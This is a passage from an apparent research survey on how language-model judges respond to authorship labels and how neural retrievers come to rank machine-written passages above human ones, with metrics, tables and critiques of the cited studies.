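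When two texts are closely matched, a small change in a judge's scores can cause a large change in its choices. Suppose the difference between a judge's scores for the two texts averages zero across pairs, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If labeling a text "human" instead of "AI" raises its score by 0.45 points, the machine's text wins 33% of pairs under true labels and 67% under swapped ones. That effect is as big as the one in the 13 models.

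### People compared with models

Haverals and Martin conclude that models amplify a human bias, because the label effect was 2.5 times as large in models as in people, and all 13 models exceeded the human average. This ratio probably depends on the people and the task, since the workers in Zhu and colleagues' study shifted by 32 to 37 points, about as much as the models did on Queneau.

In one experiment, labels saying whether a human or an AI wrote a text swayed people more than models. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 people news comments, half of which contained a logical fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. On a five-point scale of logical accuracy, people rated the fallacious comments 2.40 with no label, 2.53 when labelled as written by an AI and 3.35 when labelled as written by a human. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the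 same comments, and their ratings did not differ significantly between any two labels.

These models were newer than most in the Queneau experiments, but the task may matter more than their age, since a study described below found that 2026 models respond to labels. An evaluator can find a fallacy by following the argument, whereas judging which text better imitates a style is largely a matter of taste. *Label Over Logic?* also had evaluators rate one comment at a time, so a small label effect couldn't tip a close choice between two texts.

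*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference between tasks. Six models judged pairs of factual answers and pairs of stories labelled "human" and "LLM", and the researchers then swapped the labels. GPT-4o's choices shifted towards the human label by 6 points on answers and 16 on stories. Qwen3's shifted by 7 points on answers and 25 on stories. Across all six models, the shift on stories ranged from 7 to 45 points.

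The judges also responded to other labels. Calling one author educated and the other uneducated moved Qwen3's choices between stories by 74 points. Gender labels moved no judge's choices by more than 6 points, and in no consistent direction. The models seem to treat an "AI" label much as they treat a statement about education, as a hint about quality. Two judges were also tested with text labelled as from "an unknown source", and both slightly preferred text labelled as a language model's.

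Asking a judge for its reasons wouldn't reveal the label's effect. Marioriyad and colleagues found that the judges' explanations mentioned the human or AI label in at most 2% of cases. In the second Queneau experiment, swapping the labels reversed the verdict in about a third of comparisons, and the stated reasons changed with it. Models praised the phonetic spelling in the human-written Cockney passage as a serious attempt at the accent when the labels were true, but one called the same passage "caricatured" when they were swapped. GPT-4's Cockney version, which relied on slang, was chosen 23% of the time with true labels and 90% with swapped labels.

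### Agreeing with a statement

The most widely reported label study found a much smaller penalty. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 controversial topics and rate how much they agreed with each one. The researchers repeated the ratings under ten conditions, such as no named source, "a person", a person of a given nationality, "an LLM" or a particular model. The preprint, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), reports each model's responses.

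Attributing a statement to a language model lowered agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 by 0.85 points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek Reasoner and 0.34 for Grok 2, compared with no attribution. Attributing it to "a person" also lowered agreement a little in these three models, so the gap between the human and AI labels was even smaller. OpenAI's o3-mini agreed slightly more with statements that had either label.

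In the University of Zurich's announcement, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, Spitale says the results suggest "a built-in distrust of machine-generated content". That is a strong claim to base on a difference of less than one point, although agreement without labels was already above 90, which may have left little room for a label to matter. The models were also rating their agreement with an opinion, which is different from judging prose.

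Nationality had a larger effect. Attributing statements to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 6 points overall and by 24 on international politics. DeepSeek scored its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85 when it came from "a person" and at 0 when it came from "a person from China", explaining that a Chinese person should not be expected to hold that view. It seems to have judged whether the statement suited its author rather than whether it was reasonable. Some "AI" labels may work in the same way, by leading a model to consider what an AI ought to write.

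### "Your own" and "another language model"

None of these experiments shows whether a model favours text merely because it is told that it wrote it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* tested this with the sets of story constraints described earlier, on which the judges had shown no significant self-preference without labels. The researchers matched each judge's own selections with others that it had rated about equally, which gave 400 pairs for ten judges. They presented the selections one at a time, labelled as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". They named no model because a model's reputation could affect the scores. In an earlier study by Saraf and others (2025), which they cite, the label "Claude" raised the scores given by models from several companies.

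The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale compared with the "other" label. The increase was the same whether or not the label was true, and all ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Who actually wrote the text changed scores by only 0.02 points. Compared with their ratings without labels, six judges raised scores for work labelled "own" and lowered them for work labelled "other". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for "own" work, while GPT-5.5 only lowered them for "other" work.

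The effect was weaker and less uniform for research proposals, which another model had first rewritten in a common style. Telling a model that a proposal was its own raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.1.

Germani and Spitale found nearly the opposite when they asked models to rate their agreement with statements labelled as the models' own. Agreement fell in three of the four models, whether the label was true or false, and rose slightly only in o3-mini. Their models were older and were rating opinions, and models may hold their own opinions to a stricter standard. DeepSeek rated its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 50 when given no source and at 0 when told that it was the author, explaining that the statement contradicted the One-China policy. Models' preference for text labelled as their own is well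 supported for judgments of quality but may not extend to agreement.

### Machine prose with and without a label

The penalty for an "AI" label may seem to contradict the choice experiments, in which models picked GPT-4's unlabelled product listings 89% of the time. But wording and a stated author are separate inputs, and a model can respond to them in opposite directions. In the simplest case, their effects add up:

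$$\text{score}=Q+\alpha M+\lambda H$$

Here $Q$ is the text's quality, $M$ is 1 if a machine wrote it and 0 otherwise, and $H$ is 1 if the label names a human and 0 if it names an AI. Tests without labels measure $\alpha$ together with any difference in quality, while label swaps measure only $\lambda$. Both $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ can be positive, in which case a model favours machine-written text and also text labelled as human.

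In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of the label and the actual source in one experiment. They took 150 health questions with answers by professionals, had GPT-4o write answers of similar length and format, and showed models both sets of answers, labeled sometimes as human-written and sometimes as AI-written. All eight models they tested rated an answer as more trustworthy when it was labeled as human-written. All eight also rated GPT-4o's answers as more trustworthy than the professionals', regardless of the label.

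The 40 people in the study showed the same two effects. Their average trust on a five-point scale was as follows.

| Answer written by | Labelled "AI" | Labelled "human" |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | 3.56 | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o | 3.78 | 3.92 |

Labeling an answer as human-written added 0.11 to 0.14 points, and machine authorship added 0.22 to 0.25, so the two effects were close to additive. When the labels were true, the machine's answer still led by 0.11 points. People also preferred GPT-4o's answers, so those answers may have been better. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the models' preference is bias.

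A true label outweighs the advantage of machine prose only if the label's effect is larger. In the second Queneau experiment, the advantage was small, and labelling reduced the machine text's share from 54.5% to 39.9%. The advantage was much larger for product listings, where GPT-4's share was 89%. If a label had the strength assumed in the earlier illustration, true labels would lower that share to about 78%. This estimate is rough because none of these experiments labelled product listings.

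Labels also give people a reason to lie about who wrote a text. In the health experiment, people gave their highest ratings to machine-written answers labelled as human, which benefited from both the machine's writing and the human label. A seller who uses a model to write a listing and claims to have written it unaided may gain in the same way if no one checks.

### Trust in advisers

A model's stated trust can also differ from what it relies on. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) studied this in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, using advisers who make predictions rather than comparing prose. Eight models available in mid-2024 rated, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with 27 tasks, from piloting a plane to recommending music. Every model rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. Calling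 the algorithm an "LLM agent" lowered its ratings further.

The models then saw ten past predictions by each adviser, along with the outcomes, and bet on which adviser would do better next. One adviser had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human was the more accurate adviser in half of the trials and the algorithm in the other half, so a model that followed the record would have bet on each equally often. The models bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance or reoffending. They favoured it least when the task was to predict heart disease, but still chose it in 53% of trials and the human in 35%.

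These models therefore stated more trust in people but relied more on algorithms, sometimes against the evidence. If the same mismatch between stated trust and behavior exists for prose, an assistant's stated trust in AI-written product listings would be a poor guide to which product it will recommend.

### Is it discrimination by identity?

Laurito and colleagues call the preference for machine-written descriptions potential discrimination, although in their reply to Yu they concede that "identity" is mainly a useful way to think about the preference. The label experiments support that concession. If models chose machine text because a machine had written it, an "AI" label should help the text, but it usually hurts. The preference in unlabelled tests therefore looks more like a response to style or quality than to machine authorship.

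Models do respond to authorship labels. They tend to favour humans over AI and, when judging quality, work labelled as their own over another model's. In the constraint experiment, eight of the ten judges lowered their scores when told that "another language model" had made the selection.

A model may respond differently to an author it infers from the wording than to one named in a label. In the Queneau experiments, true labels cut the machine's share by 15 to 20 points. They would have added no information if the models had already worked out who wrote each passage and treated that guess like a label. So either the models hadn't identified the authors, or an unstated guess affects them less than a label does, or differently. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* leaves open whether cues such as style produce the same bias as its labels. This could be tested by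 having a selector write down who it thinks wrote each text before it chooses. If its preference for machine prose then shrank, its guess would be working like a label once it was explicit.

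## How retrievers rank paired human and machine passages

In the experiments so far, the models that chose between texts could also write text themselves. Neural retrievers can't write text, so if they also rank machine-written passages higher, a preference for machine text can exist without self-preference.

### Two versions in one collection

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, named source bias and set up the test that later studies have used. They used two collections in which people had marked the relevant passages for each query. SciFact has 300 scientific claims to check against 5,183 abstracts, and NQ320K has 7,830 Google questions to answer from 109,739 Wikipedia texts. They had Llama 2 rewrite every text, with only an instruction to rewrite it. They had ChatGPT do the same for SciFact, but not for NQ320K because it would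 have cost too much. They then put the human and machine versions into one collection, gave each machine version the relevance label of its original, and checked which version retrievers ranked higher.

The rewriting model wasn't given the queries, so it couldn't tailor a passage to a question the way the models in Tan and colleagues' question-answering experiment did.

The test only works if both versions mean the same thing. The researchers and their colleagues compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which version a machine had written. By majority vote, they judged the two versions equally relevant to the query in all the SciFact pairs and 98% of the NQ320K pairs, and equally well written in 86% of the SciFact pairs and 90% of the NQ320K pairs. When they saw a difference in quality, they favoured the human version about as often as the machine one. Fifty pairs are too few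 to rule out a small difference, but these ratings give no sign that the machine wrote better.

TAS-B, one of the neural retrievers, did no better on machine-written abstracts than on human-written ones when it searched them separately. It put a relevant abstract first for 52.7% of SciFact claims when all the abstracts were human-written and for 50.7% when all were machine-written. When one collection held both versions, it put a relevant machine version first more often, for 31.7% of claims, compared with 20.0% for a relevant human version.

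### What Relative Δ measures

These percentages are values of *NDCG*, or normalized discounted cumulative gain, a standard score for ranked lists. It adds up credit for each relevant result, with less credit further down the list, and divides the sum by the total for the best possible order. NDCG@1 uses only the first result. When passages are rated either relevant or not, NDCG@1 equals the share of queries for which the first result is relevant.

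To compare the sources, Dai and colleagues score the same mixed ranking twice. They first count only relevant human passages as correct, and then only relevant machine passages. *Relative Δ* is the difference between the two scores divided by their average:

$$\text{Relative }\Delta=\frac{\text{NDCG}_{\text{human}}-\text{NDCG}_{\text{machine}}}{\tfrac12\left(\text{NDCG}_{\text{human}}+\text{NDCG}_{\text{machine}}\right)}\times100\%$$

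A negative Relative Δ means that machine passages rank higher. For example, the retriever ANCE scored 15.3 for human passages and 24.7 for Llama 2's on SciFact. The difference, −9.4, divided by the average, 20.0, gives a Relative Δ of −47%.

Xion and Nejdl (2026) omit the factor of one half from the formula printed in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, but their figures include it. For the same two scores, the printed formula would give −23.5%, but they report −47.0%.

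Relative Δ divides by half the sum of the two scores, so it runs from −200% to +200%, and −47% is a smaller imbalance than it may seem. For 300 claims, ANCE put a relevant human abstract first 46 times and a relevant machine abstract first 74 times. The machine's share of these 120 successes is 62%. In general, this share is one half minus a quarter of Relative Δ. If both versions were equally likely to come first, a split at least this uneven would occur a little more than 1% of the time.

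The table gives Relative Δ at the first rank. MiniLM and monoT5 are rerankers; here they reorder the top 100 results from BM25, a word-matching method.

| System | SciFact, Llama 2 | SciFact, ChatGPT | NQ320K, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (word matching) | +25.6% | +30.5% | +70.5% |
| BM25 (word matching) | +23.9% | 0.0% | +16.5% |
| ANCE | −47.0% | −31.4% | −26.9% |
| BERM | −37.0% | −32.8% | −51.8% |
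| TAS-B | −45.3% | −22.1% | −7.1% |
| Contriever | −25.5% | −31.6% | −22.6% |
| MiniLM (reranker) | −42.2% | −64.4% | – |
| monoT5 (reranker) | −67.3% | −59.4% | – |

Every neural system favoured the machine versions. However, first-rank results show how often one version outranks the other, not how far apart their scores are. Two versions of one passage should have similar scores, and even a tiny difference decides which comes first. ANCE's figure on SciFact shrinks from −47% for the first result to −14% over the top five, presumably because both versions often appear in the top five. The bias therefore matters most where a searcher or an AI assistant uses only the first result.

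### Sixteen datasets

*Cocktail* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 16 datasets, including medical, financial and fact-checking searches, using a small Llama 2 model to rewrite the passages. Eight neural retrievers and two rerankers averaged a Relative Δ of −29.7% at the first rank, which puts the machine-written passages' share at about 57%. That is far below the 89% of choices that went to GPT-4's product listings, although rewriting a passage also changes it less than writing a new listing does.

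Fifteen of the datasets are older than current language models, so a generator's training data may have included their questions and answers. The researchers built the last one, NQ-UTD, from 80 questions about events between November 2023 and January 2024, such as which company released the machine-learning framework MLX. The neural systems averaged −39.3% on NQ-UTD, so the effect does not depend on the test material being in the generator's training data.

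Some retrievers are built on RoBERTa, an older language model from Meta, which also made Llama 2. These retrievers might therefore prefer Llama 2's text. *Cocktail* allows a fair comparison because it includes two retrievers trained with the same script, one from RoBERTa and one from Google's BERT. The RoBERTa retriever averaged −25.9% and the BERT retriever −28.5%, so if anything, the BERT retriever preferred Llama 2's text more strongly.

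Individual results vary widely, partly because some datasets have only 40 or 50 queries. The MiniLM reranker's figure on Touché-2020, a set of 49 queries about controversial topics, is −127%. The average for HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several passages, is +1.9%, mainly because both rerankers favoured human text.

Over the 16 datasets, the rerankers' averages of −32.9% and −29.2% fall within the neural retrievers' range of −25.1% to −36.0%, although rerankers had looked more biased than retrievers on SciFact. BM25 averaged +22.0% and DRAGON, a neural retriever, averaged −36.0%, but using DRAGON instead of BM25 to supply the rerankers' candidates moved their final results only about 4 points further towards machine text. A first stage that favours human text therefore does little to offset the bias of a neural reranker that follows it.

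Dai and colleagues also report that more accurate neural systems were more biased, with a correlation of −0.77 between accuracy and Relative Δ. The correlation is based on ten systems whose average bias differs by only 11 points, and a later survey, described below, includes accurate retrievers with almost no average bias.

The benchmark has some weaknesses. When Llama 2 refused to rewrite a passage, the researchers kept the human text as the "machine" version, which can only weaken any measured preference. For four datasets, they generated several rewrites and filtered them with BERT to make the test harder, which could have changed the size of the bias in those datasets.

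### Thirteen retrievers

All the neural systems in both studies had learned from MS MARCO or similar relevance labels. Huang and colleagues used 14 of the *Cocktail* datasets to compare 13 retrievers trained in different ways. Five had learned mainly from queries paired with passages that people had marked relevant. Another five were general-purpose embedding models, which turn text into vectors for search and many other uses and may have been trained on some search data. The other three were unsupervised models, which learn without relevance labels, for example by matching two extracts from one document.

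Their measure, *ΔNDSR@5*, ignores relevance and counts only who wrote the top five results. For each source $c$, human or machine, it adds up the weights of the ranks that source occupies:

$$\text{NDSR}_c@5=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{5}w_i\,[\text{source}_i=c]}{\sum_{i=1}^{5}w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{\log_2(1+i)}$$

The five ranks have weights of 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39. ΔNDSR@5 is the human value minus the machine value, so it ranges from −1 (machine text fills all five places) to +1 (human text fills all five).

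If a retriever always ranks the machine version of each passage directly above the human version, machine text holds ranks 1, 3 and 5, with 64% of the weight. Human text holds the other 36%, which gives a value of −0.28. A value of −0.10 is therefore more than a third of the way from zero to this case. Values below −0.28 occur only when machine passages displace some human ones further down the list or out of the top five.

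Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* because relevance labels are usually incomplete. In their example, human passages take six of ten places, including the top two, but nobody has judged the top two for relevance. Machine text therefore scores higher on a relevance-based measure, 0.93 to 0.68. Because the new measure ignores relevance, however, it counts a preference among irrelevant passages as much as one among relevant passages.

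The table summarizes the survey's results. Each combination is one retriever tested on one dataset.

| Training | Combinations favouring machine text | Strongest for machine text | Strongest for human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance labels (5 retrievers) | 70 of 70 | −0.340 (coCondenser, TREC-COVID) | none |
| General-purpose (5) | 29 of 70 | −0.236 (GTE, TREC-COVID) | +0.642 (BCE, Climate-FEVER) |
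| Unsupervised (3) | 16 of 42 | −0.348 (E5, NFCorpus) | +0.428 (SimCSE, DL19) |

Among retrievers trained on relevance labels, 61 of the 70 results are statistically significant. The retrievers' averages all lie between −0.10 and −0.12, so the preference is moderate and varies little from one retriever to another.

Neither of the other two groups consistently favoured human or machine text. GTE favoured machine text on 13 of the 14 datasets, while BCE favoured human text on 12, often strongly. The unsupervised version of Contriever favoured human passages on MS MARCO (+0.280) and machine passages on HotpotQA (−0.273). Xion and Nejdl found a similar split with E5's unsupervised version, which had a Relative Δ of −117% on SciFact and +51% on NQ320K. Source bias is therefore a property of some neural retrievers, not all. The next section examines the most obvious possible cause, training on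 relevance labels.

These results also weaken the claim that accuracy leads to bias. BGE, a general-purpose model, and DRAGON, which learned from relevance labels, were about equally accurate (average NDCG@5 of 0.60 and 0.59), but their average ΔNDSR@5 was −0.01 for BGE and −0.10 for DRAGON.

### Passage length

In most datasets, Llama 2's rewrites are 2% to 19% shorter than the originals. Retrievers tend to favour short passages, so they might favour machine text only because it is shorter. Huang and colleagues tested this by having another model, Qwen2.5 7B, write versions that were 3% to 45% longer than the human originals.

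With the longer versions, the average for the five retrievers trained on relevance labels moved from about −0.10 to −0.05. The retrievers still favoured the machine versions in 64 of the 70 combinations, but only 34 of those results were significant. On HotpotQA, four of the five retrievers switched to favouring human text.

Length thus seems to explain part of the size of the preference, but not why it favors machine text. The estimate is rough because the new versions came from a different generator and the retrievers may have scored them lower for padding as well as for length. The machine text usually ranked higher both in the first test, where it was shorter than the human text, and in the second, where it was longer, so it would probably rank higher at equal length too.

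### Search by matching words

Older search methods score a passage by the query words it contains, giving more weight to rare words. They favoured human text in the first study, but Huang and colleagues' study suggests that this preference depends on who wrote the query, so these methods may not be a safe alternative to neural retrievers.

Researchers had Llama 3 8B rewrite the passages of eight datasets and GPT-4 rewrite the queries, then tested four word-matching methods. With human queries, all 32 combinations of method and dataset favoured human passages. With GPT-4's queries, the preference for human passages weakened in every combination and reversed in half of them. For TF-IDF on financial questions, the preference went from +0.069 to −0.110 on a scale from −1 to 1.

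This happens because people and models choose different words. When Llama 3 rewrites a passage, it often replaces "important" with "significant" and "mostly" with "typically". A person's query containing "important" will then match the human version, while a model's query containing "significant" will match the machine version.

The researchers formalize this for a method called query likelihood, which adds up the log probabilities that a passage gives to the query's words. If $P_Q$ is the distribution of words in the queries and $P_D$ the distribution in the passages, the expected score has an upper limit:

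$$E[\text{score}]\le-\text{KL}(P_Q\,\|\,P_D)+\sum_w P_Q(w)\log P_Q(w)$$

The KL term measures how far the passages' word use is from the queries', and is zero when they are identical. The second term depends only on the queries, so passages whose vocabulary is closer to the queries' have a higher limit. A higher limit doesn't guarantee a higher average score, but in the experiments, the difference in KL between the two sources correlated with the preference at 0.93 to 0.96 across datasets and query types for all four methods.

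This advantage for human writers could shrink as AI assistants write more of the queries, and it is not completely reliable even with human queries. In *Cocktail*, BM25's average of +22.0% comes mostly from three datasets that share the MS MARCO collection. Its average over the other 13 is only +5.3%, and its result on Natural Questions is −17.9%. The later study found the opposite sign for BM25 on Natural Questions, +0.157, but it used a different generator and a measure that ignores relevance.

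### A language model as relevance judge

A language model can also judge relevance directly, and search companies use such judgments to evaluate their systems. Balog and colleagues tested whether machine-written prose affects these judgments. They took 4,000 pairs of queries and MS MARCO passages, divided equally among four levels of relevance, and had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro then judged the originals and the rewrites.

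The judge did not rate the rewrites as more relevant than the originals, and it gave them low ratings slightly more often. The researchers also took rankings ordered by human relevance labels and replaced the passages with their rewrites. On one set of queries, the judge's NDCG@10 was 0.868 with the rewrites and 0.883 with the originals. On another, it was 0.825 with the rewrites and 0.818 with the originals. Neither difference was significant. The judge and the rewriter are both Gemini models, so a preference for text from the same model family should have raised the ratings, as should a general preference for machine text.

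This agrees with Chen, Jin and colleagues' result for GPT-3.5, which rated machine paraphrases higher for quality but not for suitability to a question. Style may affect a judge's ratings less when it is judging passages against a specific question. But the test is also less sensitive than a ranking, because the judge rated one passage at a time on a four-point scale. A slight preference could leave every rating unchanged, while in a retriever it could decide which of two near-identical passages comes first. Balog and colleagues call their study preliminary and limit the result to this pair of models.

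Researchers have found that model judges favour rankings produced by other models, even when all the passages are human-written. On one set of queries, a ranking ordered by human relevance labels scored 0.892 with human judges, and the best model-made ranking scored 0.747. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the human-label ranking scored 0.864 and the model-made ranking scored 0.947.

Balog and colleagues interpret this as a large bias towards rankers built on language models. The comparison is less fair than it looks, because the first ranking follows the same labels that the human judges' score is based on. Any second judge who sometimes disagreed with those labels, including another person, would probably give that ranking a lower score. The models agree with one another about relevance, but this experiment doesn't show whether they make the same mistakes or are sometimes right where the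 human labels are wrong.

### Different generators

Retrievers trained on relevance labels also prefer rewrites by models other than Llama 2. The first study found this preference with ChatGPT's rewrites. Huang and colleagues repeated part of their survey with rewrites by Qwen3-32B, a model from 2025, and all 25 combinations of five retrievers and five datasets favoured the machine versions. The retrievers' averages ranged from −0.08 to −0.11, compared with −0.09 to −0.15 for Llama 2's rewrites of the same datasets.

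Rerankers do not always prefer machine rewrites. Balog and colleagues had RankT5 score the 4,000 original passages and Gemini's rewrites of them. Most scores barely changed, and the few that changed more went up about as often as down. The monoT5 reranker, built on a smaller model of the same type, had strongly favoured ChatGPT's rewrites of SciFact passages. The two tests used different generators, rerankers and passages, so it is unclear which difference explains why RankT5 showed no such preference.

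None of these studies put several models' versions of the same passage into one collection, which would show whether retrievers favour some generators over others. In the first study, Llama 2's abstracts did better than ChatGPT's with ANCE, BERM and TAS-B, and worse with Contriever. This difference was weaker and less consistent than in the product experiments, where every selector favoured GPT-4's listings more than GPT-3.5's.

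## How training gives retrievers the preference

In the survey of 13 retrievers, all those trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text, while the others showed no consistent preference. This suggests that the labels cause the preference, but the retrievers also differed in their starting networks, data and training methods. Several researchers have therefore looked for the cause directly, mostly by changing one part of a retriever's training or of the text it ranks and keeping the rest the same.

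A neural retriever usually learns in two stages. In *pretraining*, a network such as BERT reads a large amount of text with some words hidden and learns to predict the missing words. In *fine-tuning*, the same network learns from queries and passages to give relevant passages higher scores. Some retrievers also go through an unsupervised stage in between, such as learning to match two pieces of the same document.

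### A shared design

Early explanations of source bias were based on the close resemblance between retrievers and text generators. Both are transformers, a type of neural network, and both learn language by predicting words. Dai and colleagues also suggested that machine rewrites have a more focused meaning with less noise, which would make them easier to match to a query.

The unsupervised versions of Contriever and SimCSE often favour human text, even though they have the same design and pretraining as the biased retrievers. This suggests that the shared design is not enough to cause the preference.

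Retrievers don't seem to have a special preference for text from their own company's language models either. *Perplexity-Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested retrievers built on Meta's RoBERTa and Google's BERT on SciFact. The RoBERTa retriever favoured text by Meta's Llama 2 more strongly, with a Relative Δ of −30% for the top three results against −12% for the BERT one. But the gap was even wider for text by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (−35% against −5%), so in this test the RoBERTa retriever favoured machine text more strongly whether it came from Meta's model or OpenAI's.

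Pretraining may still be necessary for the preference, because a network has to detect a style before it can score text in that style higher. None of these experiments included a neural retriever without pretraining, so they can't rule this out.

### Predictable text

Machine text is usually more predictable than human text, and a retriever might favour it for that reason, as some language-model judges seem to. Wang and colleagues tested this idea by varying how predictable the machine text was.

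They had Llama 2 rewrite passages at six settings of its *temperature*, which controls how random its word choices are. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely next word. At 1, it picks words at random according to their probabilities, so unlikely words appear more often and perplexity rises. The meaning should stay the same, because every version is a rewrite of the same passage.

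The researchers measured perplexity by hiding words and checking how well BERT predicted them. Retrievers then scored each version's relevance to a query that the passage answers. As the temperature rose, average perplexity rose and average relevance scores fell. For ANCE, the correlation between the two was below −0.8 in all three collections: DL19 (web searches), TREC-COVID (questions about Covid-19) and SCIDOCS (scientific papers).

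That correlation is between averages, one for each temperature. Averaging removes most of the variation among passages, so the averages can fall close to a line even if perplexity is a poor predictor of any one passage's score. Temperature may also affect more than predictability, since a model that picks less likely words may make a detail vaguer or leave it out. Annotators judged the human and machine versions equally relevant in nearly every case, but they saw only 20 examples per temperature in each collection, and a retriever can respond to differences that people would ignore.

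Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 also had little effect on perplexity, closing less than a tenth of the gap between human and machine text.

To estimate the effect of perplexity more carefully, Wang and colleagues used the difference between human and machine versions instead of temperature. Their method, two-stage regression, needs an *instrument*: something that changes the suspected cause and affects the outcome in no other way. They chose the text's source. The first stage predicts a passage's perplexity from whether a machine wrote it, and the second predicts its relevance score from that predicted perplexity. Because source has only two values, the result comes down to a ratio of differences between averages:

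$$\hat\beta_2=\frac{\bar R_{\text{machine}}-\bar R_{\text{human}}}{\bar P_{\text{machine}}-\bar P_{\text{human}}}$$

The estimate is the change in relevance score, $R$, for each one-unit increase in perplexity, $P$. In one set of results for ANCE on DL19, the estimate was −0.44, and machine text had a perplexity 0.44 lower than human text on the researchers' scale. This implies that the machine versions scored about 0.19 higher. Across six retrievers and three collections, 16 of the 18 main estimates are negative, and 10 of those are statistically significant.

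The ratio's numerator is the source bias, measured in scores. The method attributes all of it to perplexity because it assumes that source affects scores only through perplexity. If retrievers favoured machine text for its sentence structure, the calculation would give the same negative number. The regression therefore estimates how strong the effect would be if perplexity were the only cause, but it doesn't show that perplexity is the cause.

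### Why predictability might raise a score

Wang and colleagues also propose a reason for a retriever to reward predictable text. Pretraining reduces a loss $\mathcal{L}_1$, which is low when the network predicts the hidden words well. Fine-tuning reduces a loss $\mathcal{L}_2$, which is low when a relevant passage gets a high score. Under certain conditions, they derive a relation between the gradients of the two losses, which describe how each loss responds to a small change in the passage's vectors $d$:

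$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_2}{\partial d}=K\odot\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_1}{\partial d}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the entries of $K$ are positive. A change that makes the passage's words easier to predict would then also raise its relevance score. If so, networks that predict words better should make retrievers that are both more accurate and more biased.

The analysis depends on strict conditions. The vectors of a query and a relevant passage must point in exactly the same direction, the layer that predicts words must have a convenient algebraic form, and fine-tuning must leave the network compatible with that layer. The analysis also covers only retrievers that average the vectors of a passage's words, and it replaces the usual formula for word probabilities with a simpler one.

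The printed proof also has errors. $K$ is positive only if a certain sum is below 1, but under the paper's assumptions that sum adds up the positive entries of a vector of length 1, so it is at least 1. A reversed sign elsewhere in the proof appears to cancel this error. The theorem is better treated as a suggestion than as a result about real retrievers.

The evidence for its predictions is mixed. Among the retrievers Wang and colleagues tested, those that predicted words better were also more accurate, except for Contriever. However, in the survey, BGE was accurate but showed no clear average preference for machine text.

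### Before and after relevance training

All six retrievers in the perplexity study had already been trained on MS MARCO. Xion and Nejdl therefore compared four unsupervised retrievers before and after different kinds of fine-tuning. The AugTriever models in the table were trained on program-generated queries. The figures are Relative Δ at the first rank, where a negative value means that machine text ranks higher. In the last two columns, the retrievers were trained on either the human-written or the machine-written version of the collection they later searched.

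| Retriever and test | Unsupervised | After MS MARCO | After human version | After machine version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, SciFact | +19.9 | −25.5 | −16.5 | −57.1 |
| E5, SciFact | −117.2 | −37.7 | −10.0 | −16.7 |
| AugTriever TQGen+, SciFact | −11.3 | −75.9 | +17.1 | −24.5 |
| AugTriever All, SciFact | +8.4 | −71.4 | −10.2 | −54.8 |
| Contriever, NQ320K | +17.7 | −22.6 | +96.4 | −49.7 |
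| E5, NQ320K | +51.0 | −17.2 | +43.7 | −5.7 |
| AugTriever TQGen+, NQ320K | −95.6 | +7.4 | +46.4 | +16.1 |
| AugTriever All, NQ320K | −91.3 | −5.3 | +32.6 | −3.6 |

The unsupervised retrievers had no common preference. After they were trained on MS MARCO, seven of the eight results favoured machine text. Only five of the eight had moved towards machine text, though Xion and Nejdl describe the shift as consistent. The other three had started with a strong preference for machine text, which weakened in two cases and reversed in one. Training on MS MARCO thus seems to move retrievers towards a moderate preference for machine text, whatever they preferred before.

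Contriever gives the clearest evidence because its MS MARCO version was a public release and was more accurate than the unsupervised one. The three retrievers that the researchers trained on MS MARCO themselves became worse at searching. After training, TQGen+ put a relevant abstract first for only about 10% of SciFact claims, down from 46%, so its figure of −75.9 rests on roughly 29 successful searches.

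In all eight comparisons, results shifted towards machine text when retrievers were trained on the machine-written version of a collection instead of the human-written one. For Contriever on NQ320K, the figure went from +96.4 to −49.7. Xion and Nejdl warn of a feedback loop in which machine text spreads on the web and retrievers that learn from it may rank it higher.

These shifts may partly reflect prior exposure to particular passages. The retrievers were trained on passages from the collection they later searched, so a retriever trained on the human version of a Wikipedia text might rank it above a rewrite. This can't explain the effect of training on MS MARCO, because SciFact and NQ320K are different collections.

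Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran a broader version of the same test in *Data, Not Model*, the original title of the paper with the survey of 13 retrievers. They fine-tuned three unsupervised retrievers on MS MARCO and tested each on 14 datasets before and after. The averages below are calculated from their ΔNDSR@5 results, where negative values again mean a preference for machine text.

| Retriever | Average before | Average after | Datasets favouring machine text, before | After |
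|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +0.02 | −0.07 | 7 | 12 |
| E5 | −0.02 | −0.11 | 8 | 13 |
| SimCSE | +0.17 | −0.09 | 1 | 13 |

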